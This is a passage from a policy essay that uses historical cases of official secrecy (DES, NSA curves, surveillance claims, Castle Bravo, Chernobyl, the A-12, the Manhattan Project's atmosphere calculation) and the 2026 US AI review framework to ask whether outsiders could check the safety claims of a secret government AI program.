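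The critics also distrusted the S-boxes, eight tables of numbers that scramble the data. Some suspected that the NSA had hidden a weakness in them that only it could exploit. Hellman and several colleagues studied the tables in 1976 and found patterns they couldn't account for, some of which seemed to strengthen the cipher and others to weaken it. In 1978 the Senate Select Committee on Intelligence, which could see classified material, concluded that the NSA had not tampered with the design. It published only a summary of its findings, so outsiders had to take this conclusion on trust too.

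Around 1990 two Israeli cryptographers, Eli Biham and Adi Shamir, published a method called differential cryptanalysis. An attacker encrypts many pairs of messages that differ in a chosen way, then studies how those differences affect the output. The method easily broke several other ciphers, but DES resisted it unusually well, and small changes to its tables often made it much weaker. Don Coppersmith, one of the IBM designers, explained in *The Data Encryption Standard (DES) and its strength against attacks* (1994) that the team had known about the method in 1974 and had designed the tables to withstand it. After discussions with the NSA, they kept the method secret because it was powerful against many other ciphers.

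The NSA had therefore helped to make the tables stronger and the key weaker. Critics could show almost immediately that the key was too short, since they needed only arithmetic and a guess about chip prices. They could not judge the tables until about 13 years later, when public researchers rediscovered what the designers knew. The secrecy had a sound purpose, but it also led honest experts to suspect sabotage in the tables, which were the best part of the design.

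DES was in some ways easy for outsiders to check. Anyone could run the cipher on their own computer, and a growing number of cryptographers wanted to be the one who broke it. In 1993 the Japanese cryptographer Mitsuru Matsui published another attack. The tables gave no special protection against it, so outsiders eventually went beyond what the designers had prepared for. Critics of a secret AI model would not have access to the system, and under a long ban they would not have a growing field of researchers either.

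### Where the elliptic-curve seeds came from

The NSA left a smaller question, about how it made some standard cryptographic curves, open for much longer. In 2000 the US government adopted standard curves for elliptic-curve cryptography, a form of public-key cryptography that now protects much of web traffic. To make some of these curves, the NSA had put a long number called a seed through a hash function, which scrambles its input so thoroughly that nobody can choose an input to get a desired result. This was supposed to reassure people that nobody had picked a curve with a hidden flaw, but the agency never explained where the seeds came from.

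If it had secretly known about a flaw that affects one curve in a billion, it couldn't have designed a seed to produce a flawed curve, but it could have tried several billion seeds and kept one that did.

This suspicion grew in 2013, when Edward Snowden, an NSA contractor, leaked many of the agency's documents. Reporters who read them concluded that the NSA had put a back door into a different standard, a random-number generator called Dual_EC_DRBG. Two Microsoft researchers had pointed out in 2007 that the generator's unexplained constants could hide a back door. After the leak, people had good reason to distrust any number that the NSA had supplied without an explanation.

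An NSA employee had recalled that the seeds for the ECDSA curves came from a joke phrase, and people tried for years to guess it. Filippo Valsorda, a cryptography engineer, announced a bounty for the answer in 2023. In *Claude reveals ECDSA curve origins* (October 2026), Anthropic announced that one of its internal models had found the answer in under half an hour. The seeds came from an ordinary random-number generator started from a computer's clock, not from a joke phrase. Valsorda then reproduced the result.

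Anyone can check this without trusting the NSA or Anthropic, because starting the generator at the right moment produces the published seeds. The discovery also leaves much less room for a back door. If the clock counted in seconds and each start produced one curve, someone who tried every second of a year would have had about 32 million candidates, and about a 3 percent chance of finding a flaw that affects one curve in a billion. The NSA probably didn't search for a weak curve, though it may still know of a weakness in these curves that nobody else does.

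So the curves were apparently harmless, as the government had implied. For 26 years, however, engineers had to either trust the NSA or switch, as some did, to curves with a public explanation for every constant. A one-line note about the generator would have prevented most of this problem.

The episode is encouraging for outsiders who hope to use AI to check official claims, but the public had no access to the model that solved the problem.

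### The 54 plots

When officials describe what a secret program has achieved, outsiders usually have no way to examine the work itself, as cryptographers could with DES and the elliptic curves.

Snowden's leak also revealed that the NSA was collecting records of most Americans' phone calls, including the numbers and times but not what people said. In June 2013 Keith Alexander, the agency's director, defended its surveillance by telling Congress that it had helped prevent more than 50 potential terrorist events. Officials soon settled on 54, a count that covered both the phone records program and a separate program that collected the communications of foreigners abroad.

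At a Senate hearing that October, Alexander agreed that not all of the 54 were plots and that only 13 had any connection to the United States. He said the phone records had made a difference in one or perhaps two cases.

In January 2014 the Privacy and Civil Liberties Oversight Board, an independent federal agency whose members could see classified material, published its *Report on the Telephone Records Program*. The board closely examined the dozen cases in which the government said the phone records had helped. It found no case involving a threat to the United States in which the program had made a concrete difference to the outcome of an investigation. In one case the program had arguably helped identify an unknown suspect, a San Diego taxi driver who sent money to a Somali militant group and was not planning an attack.

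New America, a research organization, reached a similar result that month without access to secret information. In *Do NSA's Bulk Surveillance Programs Stop Terrorists?*, Bergen and colleagues reviewed public records on 225 people whom they linked to terrorism and whom the United States had charged or killed. The phone records played an identifiable part in starting at most 1.8 percent of the cases. Such a study can miss cases in which prosecutors hid the role of intelligence, but the board's findings make many hidden successes unlikely.

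The officials' number had some basis. In July 2014 the board reported that the other program had been valuable and had provided the first lead to an unknown plot or suspect in about 30 of the cases the board reviewed. By giving one total for both programs, officials had credited the weak one with the successes of the strong one. Officials in an AI program could do the same without saying anything false, for example by announcing that a model had passed 54 safety tests when only two of them tested whether it was aligned.

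Neither the board nor New America could have checked the claim if Snowden had not broken the law. The NSA had been collecting the phone records since 2001, and the public had no official account of the program to question until he revealed it. The checks then took about seven months, which might be too long if officials wrongly announced that an AI model was safe.

### Executive Order 14409

The US government now has a process for judging frontier models by secret standards. On June 2, 2026, President Trump signed Executive Order 14409, *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (2026). He told several agencies to develop classified tests of AI models' "advanced cyber capabilities", such as finding and exploiting weaknesses in software. The director of the NSA, after consulting other officials, decides which models are capable enough to count as "covered frontier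 models".

The agencies also had to design a voluntary framework for developers. A company can ask whether its model is covered, give the government access for up to 30 days before releasing the model to other trusted partners, and help choose those partners. Officials may share their assessments with developers and researchers "as appropriate". The recipients could include some independent critics, but critics have no right to see anything.

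In *Transparency and Accountability Gaps in Trump's New AI Executive Order*, Hickok (2026) expects that companies will learn how their own models score, but that the engineers who built the models may not if they lack security clearances. She also objects that the order does not require an unclassified summary for Congress and gives no role to GAO, which audited the Fogbank program.

The order is a limited parallel to a secret AI program because it concerns a model's ability to attack computers and does not ban research. The Congressional Research Service's *Controlling Advanced Artificial Intelligence* (2026) describes a broader shift in federal policy away from alignment and toward protection against threats such as cyberattacks. The NSA is therefore not certifying that any model is aligned. Thousands of experts still work outside the government, and they can test a model once a company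 releases it. A ban that exempts the state would remove both the outside experts and their access to models.

It is less clear how voluntary the process is. Ten days after Trump signed the order, the Commerce Department issued its directive about Anthropic's Fable 5 and Mythos 5. The directive was aimed at foreign nationals, but it led to the suspension of public access worldwide within ninety minutes, according to the *Complaint* (2026) in a lawsuit by Protect Democracy, a nonprofit that campaigns against authoritarian government. Mythos 5 returned first to a few "trusted partners" that government agencies had selected, and nobody published their names or the selection criteria.

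The department used an export-control power, not the executive order, and lifted the controls on June 30. Still, a company that saw this may hesitate to refuse a voluntary review. In *Five Questions the US Government Should Answer*, De Mooy (2026) suspects that the companies cooperated over the summer because they expected resistance to leave them worse off.

### The unpublished framework

The agencies finished the framework by their August deadline. The White House did not plan to release it, and only participating companies would get the details, according to Axios' *White House plans to keep AI framework under wraps* (2026). An official had told reporters the day before that the text was unclassified, but that this "doesn't mean we are going to broadcast them to everyone".

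Outsiders know what the framework contains mainly from leaks. People briefed at the White House gave Axios a short description for *Scoop* (2026). The framework covers closed models, whose developers keep the weights private, if they have state-of-the-art capabilities and pose national security risks. It doesn't clearly define either condition, and it excludes models whose weights anyone can download. During a review, the model would have to stay in a high-security environment, with detailed logs of who used it.

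These precautions would protect the weights, but outsiders can't use them to judge the quality of the tests. CBS News' *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden* adds that neither the companies nor the government have to publish the results of a review, or even admit that one took place. Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, voluntarily disclosed that the company had submitted its Astra model, and he called the process "productive". That gives an outsider little to use in Bayes' rule, because a productive review could have any pass rate.

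In August, Protect Democracy filed a request under the Freedom of Information Act, which lets anyone ask for government records, subject to exemptions. The group asked for the framework's text, the terms for participants, the identity of the trusted partners and the legal authority for the arrangement. It did not ask for the classified tests or the thresholds. On September 1, it sued four agencies under the act.

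The complaint contrasts the government's review with the Hugging Face incident, for which the public had detailed accounts from both OpenAI and outside investigators within about six weeks. Evaluators now working to prevent a repeat cannot find out whether the government's review tests for the same behaviour, or whether officials are asking companies for conflicting precautions.

In September the government sent Protect Democracy 132 redacted pages, which the group shared with Gary Marcus, a cognitive scientist who often criticizes the AI industry. Marcus (2026) gave his article *Secret US AI evaluation framework has been partly revealed* the subtitle "Very partly". Protect Democracy and the government then agreed on a narrower request, but the government refused it on October 30 (The Information, *Trump Administration Refuses to Release Information on AI Testing Framework*).

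Bot Mutiny's *White House Withholds All 30 Records on Its AI Pre-Release Review Framework* (2026) summarizes the government's list of the records, which total 60 pages and were withheld in full. The framework is a seven-page Word document dated July 31. Another seven pages are a draft executive order from May, which the government cites as its record of the legal authority. The remaining 46 pages are messages telling AI companies which trusted partners could have early access to a model.

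The government withheld the framework partly under the national security exemption, writing that disclosure could cause "grave damage". That exemption protects only properly classified information, but in August a White House official had described the framework as unclassified. Perhaps somebody classified it afterwards, part of it was classified all along, or the official was wrong. Outsiders can't tell which, and Bot Mutiny had found no court ruling on the government's grounds by early November.

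### Fewer public tests, at home and abroad

Before Trump signed the order, the public could learn something about frontier models from assessments published by the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), a civilian unit of the Commerce Department that tests them. The week after he signed it, administration officials told CAISI to stop publishing while they put the order into effect. The center continued testing models internally. The Wall Street Journal broke the story, which the Hindustan Times also ran as *White House Reins In AI-Testing Unit as National-Security Concerns Grow*.

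The center had never been a strong outside check. It is part of the government, and its earlier agreements with Anthropic and OpenAI did not require it to make results public, as the Congressional Research Service points out. But it did publish findings, which other researchers could compare with their own. If a testing body reports on every model it examines, people can take some comfort from a favourable report and ask questions about a missing one. If it reports on none, outsiders can't tell from its silence whether a model is dangerous or safe, so the outsider in the Bayes example is back at 20 percent.

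By the autumn the center still wasn't publishing its research, according to an Associated Press story that the Mexican broadcaster N+ ran in Spanish. It had no permanent leader and a budget of $10 million a year, about an eighth of its British counterpart's. Two former officials said the White House had recently asked the center's staff to report informally to a White House office. Critics fear this would let politicians change or suppress findings, while others think it could bring the center more influence and money. Both may be right, since the center could use more money to run better tests without letting outsiders see them.

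That British counterpart, the UK AI Security Institute, has often tested American models before their release. In September 2026 the Office of the National Cyber Director, a White House office, asked OpenAI and Anthropic not to share new models with the institute until the US government had tested them. Politico reported the request, and the Greek news site Enikos described Politico's story in detail. Anthropic at first released Claude Mythos 5.1 only to a group of American organizations, and the institute's director confirmed to a parliamentary committee that his staff had not had access. The institute did test OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra before its release.

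A senior American official said the government wanted to examine each new model and secure American systems before the companies shared it with partners. A delay of a few weeks may be worthwhile if engineers use it to repair software at hospitals and banks. But the British institute is one of the few examiners that has expert staff and early access and answers to a different government from the NSA. If it sees a model only after the Americans have approved it, any British warning would come after the release had begun. It is also unclear whether the request was a one-off. Conner (2026) wrote in *The Many Open Questions* that outsiders still could not determine in October whether the framework rules out sharing models with foreign governments.

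### The government's reasons

The White House did not respond when Semafor asked in August why it was keeping the framework private. It has argued more generally that tests related to national security could contain classified information, according to TechRadar's *Federal agencies sued amid allegations Trump admin could be using AI framework*.

The case for classifying the tests themselves is good, and some of the critics accept it. Hickok notes that classification stops adversaries from working out which attacks the government can detect. Secret questions also make better tests, because a developer who knows the questions can train a model to do well only on those. Many open evaluators keep some of their questions private for the same reason.

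The government said it hid the trusted partners' names because companies had supplied confidential customer lists. There is also a security reason to hide them, since thieves could use a list of the organizations that have a powerful hacking model before anyone else to work out where to steal it.

Semafor's *View* offers a different defence. Its columnist thinks the reviews mainly give the government a head start in cyber offence and defence, which any government would want to keep private. He also suspects there is little to hide yet, because companies know more about AI safety than officials do and nobody can certify a model as safe. This may well be true, but it's an awkward defence of an official review. If the tests are weak, the public has more reason to want to know, because it would otherwise read a favourable result as a 5 percent risk when the true figure was nearer 17.

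None of these reasons explains why the definition of a covered model or the legal authority for the framework should be secret. De Mooy compares the framework with American export controls, under which the government has for decades published thresholds, such as the length of an encryption key, while keeping its assessment methods classified. It could similarly publish the capabilities that trigger a review. Because the scheme is voluntary, a developer who wants to avoid a review can simply not ask for one, and doesn't need to keep its model just below a published threshold.

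The Homeland Security News Wire's *The White House’s Secret AI Testing Framework Threatens Trust and Innovation* draws nearly the same distinction. It accepts secrecy for details that would help an attacker, but not for definitions and general criteria. Keeping those secret may even weaken the reviews. Semafor reported industry concern that companies left out of the briefing might not volunteer for a process they knew so little about. More than two dozen organizations have asked the White House to publish the framework, including the conservative Americans for Prosperity and the consumer group Public Citizen (Gold 2026, *Left-right coalition seeks release of White House AI framework*).

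### The White House accord and its auditors

Four weeks after Protect Democracy sued, the administration backed a kind of outside checking. On September 29, 2026, Trump and the leaders of Google, Meta, Nvidia, Anthropic, OpenAI and xAI signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. Each company promised to monitor its models' capabilities and alignment during training and use, and to have an internal team confirm that the monitoring works. It would then bring in "an independent external auditor or evaluator" to assess the same controls, according to The Western Journal's *White House Releases 4-Point AI Accord Signed by Trump and Industry Leaders* (2026). A committee of independent directors would receive the reports and make sure the company fixed any problems.

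Unlike the executive order, the accord covers alignment as well as cyber capabilities, and it could give people outside a company regular access to its safety work. Wijk and colleagues got access only by invitation, after something had gone wrong. An auditor who returned every year could learn how a company's systems normally behave and might notice a change before an incident.

An auditor under the accord checks whether a company's controls work as the company intended. If the company never thought to look for a particular fault, its controls could miss it and still pass the audit. The company also chooses the auditor, and the reports go to the company's board. Baker Botts' *Recent Developments In The Trump Administration's AI Strategy* (2026), a law firm's summary, notes that the accord has no formal enforcement mechanism. Trump called the accord "morally binding". The signers wrote that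 it might later make sense to turn these steps into law. A law could let someone other than the company choose the auditor, which could be one of the research centers that some people have proposed as assessors.

The accord also applies only to companies. Under a ban that exempts the state, the strongest models would belong to a government program. Such a program has no independent directors to receive an auditor's report and no customers who could leave if it ignored the report. Officials could still promise to hire outside auditors, but the promise would be believable only if the auditors could publish at least their conclusions, including unfavourable ones, without the program's permission.

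## Do secret programs understate their risks?

Outsiders would have less need to check official safety claims if they could rely on people inside secret programs to admit what might go wrong. Some insiders have hidden dangers they knew about, and others have reported honestly but been mistaken. This difference matters because penalties for lying don't correct an official who sincerely believes a reactor is safe.

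### Why insiders might play down a danger

The simplest reason for managers to understate a program's risks is to protect its funding, at least for now. A manager who reports a serious problem may lose that funding, and a promotion with it. GAO found in a review of American weapons programs that the incentives to continue a program grow stronger over time, presumably because more jobs and reputations come to depend on it.

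Some agencies also regulate the technology they exist to promote. An inspector at such an agency who finds a fault reports to someone whose main job is to make the technology succeed, and who may have chosen the faulty design. A government AI program that wrote and approved its own safety cases would have the same conflict of interest.

Compartmentalization can cause a program to understate its risks even if everyone in it is honest. One engineer may know that a part behaves oddly, and another may know when that behaviour would be dangerous. If the rules forbid them to talk to each other, neither can tell that there is a danger to report.

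Rivalry with another country makes delay look dangerous too, so officials accept risks that would otherwise make them stop. It also gives them a respectable reason to keep quiet about weaknesses, since admitting them might help the enemy.

Finally, people in a secret program are unlikely to be contradicted. If admitting a problem would cost a program $100 million of its budget and later exposure would cost it $400 million, a manager who cared only about the budget would keep quiet whenever the chance of exposure was below 25 percent. Independent critics raise that chance. The claim about 54 foiled plots was discredited within months once people outside the NSA could question it.

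Most managers are not this calculating, but a warning can weaken on its way up even if no one decides to hide it. If each of five managers lowers an engineer's estimate by a tenth, a 10 percent risk reaches the top as 5.9 percent (10 × 0.9⁵). If each has an 80 percent chance of passing the warning on, it reaches the top about a third of the time.

### Castle Bravo

In the Castle Bravo test on March 1, 1954, the United States exploded a hydrogen bomb at Bikini Atoll in the Marshall Islands. The planners expected a yield of 6 megatons (6 million tons of TNT) and got 15, according to the National Security Archive's *60th Anniversary of Castle BRAVO Nuclear Test* (2014). The usual explanation is that the designers expected only one of the two kinds of lithium in the bomb to add much to the explosion, but the other did too. The government was still keeping the details of the error secret sixty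 years later.

The error in the yield was almost certainly an honest mistake, because nobody would have planned for the team that fired the bomb to have to shelter from its fallout, the radioactive debris that drops from a nuclear cloud. The team took shelter in a bunker about 20 miles away. Fallout also reached 236 Marshall Islanders, 28 American servicemen and the 23 crew of a Japanese fishing boat, the *Fukuryu Maru* (*Lucky Dragon*).

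The Atomic Energy Commission's later public statements are a separate matter. Four days after the test, its information director proposed a text to release only if reporters asked (Salisbury, 1954, *Draft AEC-DOD Statement*). On March 11 the commission announced that a "routine atomic test" had unexpectedly exposed some people to radioactivity, that there were no burns, and that all were well. Radiation burns can take about two weeks to appear, so the announcement may have been true when officials wrote it.

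The fishing boat reached port on March 14, and the Japanese press soon reported the story. On March 31 the commission's chairman, Lewis Strauss, gave reporters a much fuller account in *Statement by Lewis L. Strauss* (1954). The table compares his account with what the National Security Archive found in later records.

| What Strauss said | What later records show |
|---|---|
| The yield was "about double" the estimate | It was 2.5 times the estimate |
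| The task force "promptly evacuated" the islanders | The evacuation came two days later, after heavy fallout |
| The boat must have been "well within the danger area" | It was 14 miles outside |
| Chemicals in the coral, not radiation, probably caused the fishermen's skin lesions | The crew had received about 290 roentgens of radiation, against a limit of 3.9 for the commission's own staff |
| Doctors expected no illness among the islanders from the test | People from Rongelap, the worst-hit atoll, suffered severe health effects |

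Some of these errors could have been sincere. Strauss inferred that the boat was inside the danger area from a report that its skipper had heard the blast six minutes after seeing the flash, time for sound to travel about 77 miles. The inference would be reasonable if the danger area were a circle centered on Bikini, because a circle of its size, 57,000 square miles, would have a radius of about 135 miles. But the area also took in the other test site to the west, and its eastern edge was much closer to Bikini than that. Strauss could have checked this on the map of the area he brought to the press conference.

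He worded his remarks about burns more carefully. He said that none of the 28 Americans had any, and that the islanders, whom he had visited the week before, had seemed to him "well and happy". By then the commission's own doctors had recorded burns and hair loss among the people from Rongelap, and his failure to mention them seems deliberate.

Strauss also blamed a shift in the wind for carrying the fallout to the islands. The National Security Archive says a 2013 history published by the Pentagon's Defense Threat Reduction Agency shows that the explosion itself dumped the fallout nearby, rather like a volcano. Strauss may have believed his version, since the weather forecast had been wrong, but it was also the more convenient one because it let him blame the weather rather than the size of the bomb.

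Officials concealed more in the following months. In May the commission's medical division wrote privately that it would be "unwise to assume" that all the fishermen would recover. The commission sent this assessment to its congressional oversight committee and asked the members to keep it confidential. In July a West Coast cannery found three radioactive tuna from Japan, and the State Department decided not to tell even its own embassy in Tokyo. One of the fishermen, Aikichi Kuboyama, died in September of a liver illness that the radiation may have made worse.

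### What outsiders measured

American specialists refused, for security reasons, to tell the fishermen's doctors what the radioactive ash contained. Japanese chemists analysed it themselves and found uranium-237, an isotope that a hydrogen bomb of the kind people then imagined should not have produced in quantity. The physicist Joseph Rotblat, who had left the Manhattan Project in 1944, worked out from the Japanese data that most of the bomb's energy had come from splitting uranium. This explained why the bomb had produced so much radioactive fallout and revealed roughly how it worked. The American officials therefore had a real secret to protect, but protecting it meant withholding information from doctors about what their patients had been exposed to.

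In February 1955, almost a year after the test, the commission published a longer report on fallout with a new statement by Strauss. The commission acknowledged that fallout had threatened the lives of anyone who stayed unprotected in an area of about 7,000 square miles. Ralph Lapp, a physicist outside the government, had already published his own estimates.

The dispute then moved from the Pacific to American milk. Nuclear tests produce strontium-90, which the body treats like calcium and builds into bones and teeth. In 1953 the commission had told Congress that people could be exposed to it only by swallowing bone splinters in meat. But cows that eat contaminated grass pass some of the strontium into their milk, and milk turned out to be the more important route for children.

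The commission was studying the problem at the time through a secret program called Project Sunshine. Its scientists collected human bones from many countries and measured the strontium in them, but until the mid-1950s outsiders could not see the results or judge whether they justified the official reassurance.

In St. Louis, scientists and other residents measured children's exposure to nuclear fallout without official help. From 1959 a physician, Louise Reiss, ran a survey that asked parents to post their children's baby teeth to a laboratory. Teeth keep the strontium they absorb as they form, so measuring it showed how much had reached a child around the time of birth. Reiss reported in *Science* in 1961 that the amount had risen steeply in children born between 1951 and 1954. The survey eventually gathered about 300,000 teeth. Children born in 1963, after the heaviest testing, had around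 fifty times as much strontium-90 as those born in 1950.

The teeth showed that exposure was widespread and rising, although the levels were below the official limits and the teeth didn't show that anyone had fallen ill. Any parent could understand the finding, and it helped build support for the 1963 treaty that ended most tests above ground.

### Gofman and Tamplin

Outsiders could find out how much fallout people had absorbed, but only specialists could judge the limits, and the commission employed many of them. In 1963 it put John Gofman in charge of a new division at its Livermore laboratory to study how radiation affects health. Gofman was a physician and nuclear chemist who had worked on the Manhattan Project. Arthur Tamplin was one of his senior colleagues in the division.

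Their trouble began when they tried to correct a critic of the commission. In 1969 the physicist Ernest Sternglass claimed that fallout had killed some 400,000 American infants. Tamplin estimated 4,000. Commission officials welcomed his criticism of Sternglass but urged him to publish it without his own estimate. He refused, and Gofman supported him.

That October, Gofman and Tamplin calculated that if everyone in the United States received the average dose the rules allowed, 0.17 rads a year, it would cause about 16,000 extra cancers annually, a figure they later doubled. They wanted the limit cut to a tenth of that dose. The commission answered, correctly, that nobody expected the average dose from nuclear power to come near the limit. Gofman and Tamplin asked why, in that case, the limit had to be so high.

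Within months the laboratory had taken away most of Tamplin's staff, though it denied punishing him. By Gofman's account, the commission later stopped funding his own research on chromosomes and cancer, and in 1973 he went back to teaching at Berkeley.

In 1972 a National Academy of Sciences panel estimated that exposure at the limit would cause between 3,000 and 15,000 cancer deaths a year, most likely about 6,000, so Gofman and Tamplin had probably overestimated the danger by a factor of about five. The panel still agreed with them that the limit was needlessly high, and by then the commission had proposed much stricter rules for power plants.

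Neither man had to break secrecy law to say any of this, because the research was unclassified and they could speak at conferences and to the Senate. The commission controlled their funding but not what they published. A researcher on a secret AI model would probably depend on the program for both funding and permission to publish.

Congress abolished the Atomic Energy Commission (AEC) in October 1974. In January 1975 a new Nuclear Regulatory Commission began regulating civilian nuclear power, and a separate agency took over research and promotion. The radiation dispute was only one reason for the change. Some of the AEC's own experts had also revealed doubts about official safety assumptions at long public hearings on reactor cooling systems, and after the oil crisis Congress wanted an agency to develop every kind of energy.

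The new regulator had no authority over nuclear weapons factories, which the agency that ran them continued to oversee. In 1989 the FBI raided one of these factories, the Rocky Flats plant in Colorado, over environmental crimes, and its operator later pleaded guilty. Congress had separated promotion from policing only in the part of the industry that was already more visible to the public. A ban on AI research that exempted the state would risk leaving secret government programs without an independent regulator in the same way.

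### A reactor fault that operators did not understand

The Soviet RBMK reactor shows how some people in a program can know about a danger while others who need to know do not. After an RBMK exploded at Chernobyl, in Ukraine, in 1986, a safety group advising the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) examined the causes twice. Its second report, *The Chernobyl Accident* (IAEA, 1992), drew on Soviet inquiries that the group had not seen the first time.

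Cooling water in an RBMK absorbs some of the neutrons that keep the chain reaction going. Steam absorbs fewer, so when water boils away the reaction speeds up, which makes more steam. According to the design documents, steam would slow the reaction. Studies after the accident found that it would speed up the reaction in a reactor with well-used fuel. If such a reactor lost all its cooling water, the boost would be four to five times the amount needed to make the chain reaction too fast for any operator to control.

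The control rods had a separate fault. They absorb neutrons and slow the reaction, but each had a length of graphite attached below the absorbing part, with water beneath that. When a fully raised rod started to drop, the graphite pushed water out of the bottom of the core before the absorber arrived. For the first few seconds, an emergency shutdown could speed up the reaction there.

In 1975 an accident at the Leningrad plant showed that a surge in one part of an RBMK's core could damage it. The ministry that built nuclear weapons ran that plant, while the electricity ministry ran Chernobyl. The IAEA's advisers found that Chernobyl's staff didn't know the nature or causes of the Leningrad accident, and they blamed poor communication between the organizations that operated the reactors.

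After Leningrad, the authorities required operators to get the chief engineer's permission to keep running a reactor with the equivalent of fewer than 26 control rods in the core, and to shut it down with fewer than 15. Anatoly Dyatlov, the deputy chief engineer who supervised the test that ended in the explosion, wrote in Nuclear Engineering International that staff at Chernobyl and other plants thought the rule was meant to help them spread power evenly through the core. They did not know that with too few rods inserted the steam effect became much stronger, or that an emergency shutdown might then fail.

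The rod count was also awkward to check, because the computer that calculated it was about 50 metres from the control desk and took 10 to 15 minutes to update. On the night of the accident the operators went below the minimum, and the IAEA's advisers think the operators probably did not know the count at the critical moment.

Engineers at the Ignalina plant in Lithuania discovered the rod fault in 1983. The chief designer told the other RBMK plants about it and promised changes but never made them, and nobody adopted the operating restrictions he recommended. The IAEA's advisers described an apparently widespread view that the dangerous conditions "would never occur", but those conditions arose three years later in almost every detail.

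This looks more like overconfidence than a plot, at least before the accident. The designer had told the plants about the fault, and his colleagues seem to have believed it did not matter. After the accident, Soviet experts told an international meeting in Vienna in August 1986 that the operators had broken a series of rules, but did not mention the rods. The IAEA's advisers found this account plausible and published a report that mostly blamed the staff. The advisers also repeated the Soviet experts' false claim that continuous operation below 700 megawatts had been forbidden.

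Some foreign analysts modelled the accident from the data released in Vienna and could not make the power rise as fast as the Soviet experts said it had, so they proposed the rods as another cause. Soviet experts acknowledged the effect in 1987. The analysts could find the omission because they understood reactor physics as well as the Soviet experts did, and because the official account included numbers.

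The revised report still calls the operators' actions ill judged, because they changed the test procedure on the spot while the reactor was in a dangerous state. Dyatlov objected to this verdict in Nuclear Engineering International, arguing that a reactor that explodes under conditions nobody can avoid should not be running at all. He had an obvious interest in blaming the designers, but the evidence has become more favorable to his view since 1986.

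The RBMK was a civilian power reactor, so it is an imperfect parallel to a classified program. The IAEA's advisers put more weight on weak regulation and a poor attitude to safety throughout the Soviet industry than on secrecy itself. The discovery at Ignalina reached every plant, but nobody with the power to stop the reactors acted on it. An AI program that compartmentalized its work would also have the problem seen at Leningrad, because some of the people running a model would not know what had gone wrong with the last one.

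### The A-12

The best-documented American case concerns money. In January 1988 the US Navy hired McDonnell Douglas and General Dynamics to develop the A-12, a carrier-based bomber designed to be hard to detect on radar. The government would pay no more than $4.777 billion for development. The A-12 was a special access program, so even people with high security clearances needed separate permission to see anything about it.

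Several analysts predicted that the A-12 would cost more. The table draws on Air & Space Forces Magazine's *How the A-12 Went Down* (1991) and the Department of Defense Inspector General's *Review of the A-12 Aircraft Program* (1991).

| When | Who made the estimate | Predicted cost above the ceiling | What happened to it |
|---|---|---|---|
| March and July 1989 | A Navy cost analyst | Up to $200 million | The program manager gave his superiors a lower figure |
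| October 1989 | The Pentagon comptroller's office | $500 million | The office withdrew it after senior officials disagreed |
| March 1990 | Gary Christle, a Pentagon cost analyst | At least $1 billion | Briefers mentioned it to the defense secretary without emphasis |

Christle's office normally reviewed the costs of large contracts, but Abba (2026) recalls in *The A-12 Cost Overrun* that it could not review the A-12's because the program was so highly classified. Abba worked for Christle and clearly admires him, but the official record supports his account of the numbers. The office first got access on March 26, 1990, more than two years after the contract began, and Christle reported the billion-dollar overrun within a day or two.

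John Betti, who oversaw all Pentagon purchasing, did not press the point with Defense Secretary Dick Cheney. He considered Christle knowledgeable but, on the A-12, "a new kid on the block," though Christle was new to the program only because secrecy rules had kept him out of it.

On April 26 Cheney assured Congress that the A-12 program was sound. On May 4 the contractors told the Navy's program manager, Captain Lawrence Elberfeld, that they would very probably exceed the ceiling. Elberfeld wanted to brief the Navy's head of purchasing, Gerald Cann. His superior, Rear Admiral John Calvert, reportedly replied, "I'm not going to take a problem to [Cann] without a solution." Elberfeld cut his briefing to two pages, then to one, and then kept quiet at a meeting with Cann about buying the first production aircraft. The Navy ordered six on May 31, for $1.198 billion. The next day the contractors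 formally admitted that they could not meet the schedule, the price or some of the specifications. Cheney cancelled the program in January 1991.

Chester Paul Beach, a Navy lawyer, led the inquiry into what had gone wrong. He found that the contractors had an incentive to be optimistic, because the government would have cut their regular payments if anyone had forecast an overrun. Elberfeld had shown his superiors "good news" slides, but Beach accepted that Elberfeld had also told them forcefully about major challenges. The Navy secretary forced one admiral to retire and reassigned another, but kept Elberfeld on the promotion list.

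Calvert's decision was deliberate, but the inspector general found no evidence that anyone in the defense secretary's office had intentionally suppressed Christle's figures, and concluded that officials there had either missed their importance or dismissed them as wrong. Betti resigned even though he had asked the Navy and the contractors for reassurance and believed what they told him.

Secrecy does not explain all of this. Beach found that the existing controls could have revealed the overrun if people had used them properly, and Abba notes that similar surprises recur throughout American defense spending. But secrecy kept out the office most likely to insist on the bad news, and it hindered others too. In January 1990, a different team of Pentagon analysts had to hand its notes to General Dynamics for a security review before leaving the company's plant. One set disappeared, and the company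 then decided that the missing notes had contained nothing secret.

The A-12's cost overrun endangered nobody, so the case is only indirectly about safety. However, a cost overrun is easier to notice than a rare and catastrophic fault, because it appears in the accounts every month. A program that could not get news of a billion-dollar overrun to senior officials would probably be worse at passing on an engineer's hunch that an AI model was hiding something.

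### The calculation about the atmosphere

The Manhattan Project was as secret as any of these programs, and its physicists took seriously the worst risk they could think of. In 1942 Teller raised the possibility that an atomic bomb might ignite the atmosphere. Bethe soon found reasons to think it couldn't, but the question kept coming up, and Teller eventually argued against the possibility himself, with Emil Konopinski and Cloyd Marvin, in *Ignition of the Atmosphere with Nuclear Bombs* (1946).

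Air is mostly nitrogen. A nuclear fire could spread through it only if fusing nitrogen nuclei released enough energy to make their neighbours fuse too. Very hot gas also loses energy as radiation, so fusion would have to produce energy faster than radiation carried it away. The three physicists deliberately assumed that nitrogen fuses much more readily than they thought likely. Even so, they calculated that radiation would carry energy away at least 1.6 times as fast as fusion produced it at every temperature. The bombs of the time would also have been far too small to heat enough air to the temperatures at which that margin was narrowest.

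"Ignition of the Atmosphere with Nuclear Bombs" ends by calling further work "highly desirable", because its argument was complicated and rested on little experimental evidence. That is much franker than anything the Atomic Energy Commission told the public about Castle Bravo.

The physicists had several advantages that managers of later programs lacked. A catastrophe would have killed them along with everyone else, so none of them could gain by hiding a bad answer. They could replace each unknown quantity with a pessimistic guess and still get a reassuring result. The man who had raised the alarm helped do the calculations, alongside brilliant colleagues who enjoyed finding his mistakes.

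It is still an uncomfortable success, because the known report is dated a year after the first atomic test, no independent physicist reviewed the question beforehand, and the public had no say. The philosopher Toby Ord points out in *The Precipice* (2020) that the same community of physicists later believed a different fusion calculation that proved badly wrong at the Castle Bravo test.

AI developers share the first of these advantages if they think a misaligned system could kill everyone, though many of them think the chance is small enough to accept. They have nothing like the second, because no accepted equation predicts what a model will do. Nobody can show that a new model is safe by putting pessimistic guesses into such an equation.

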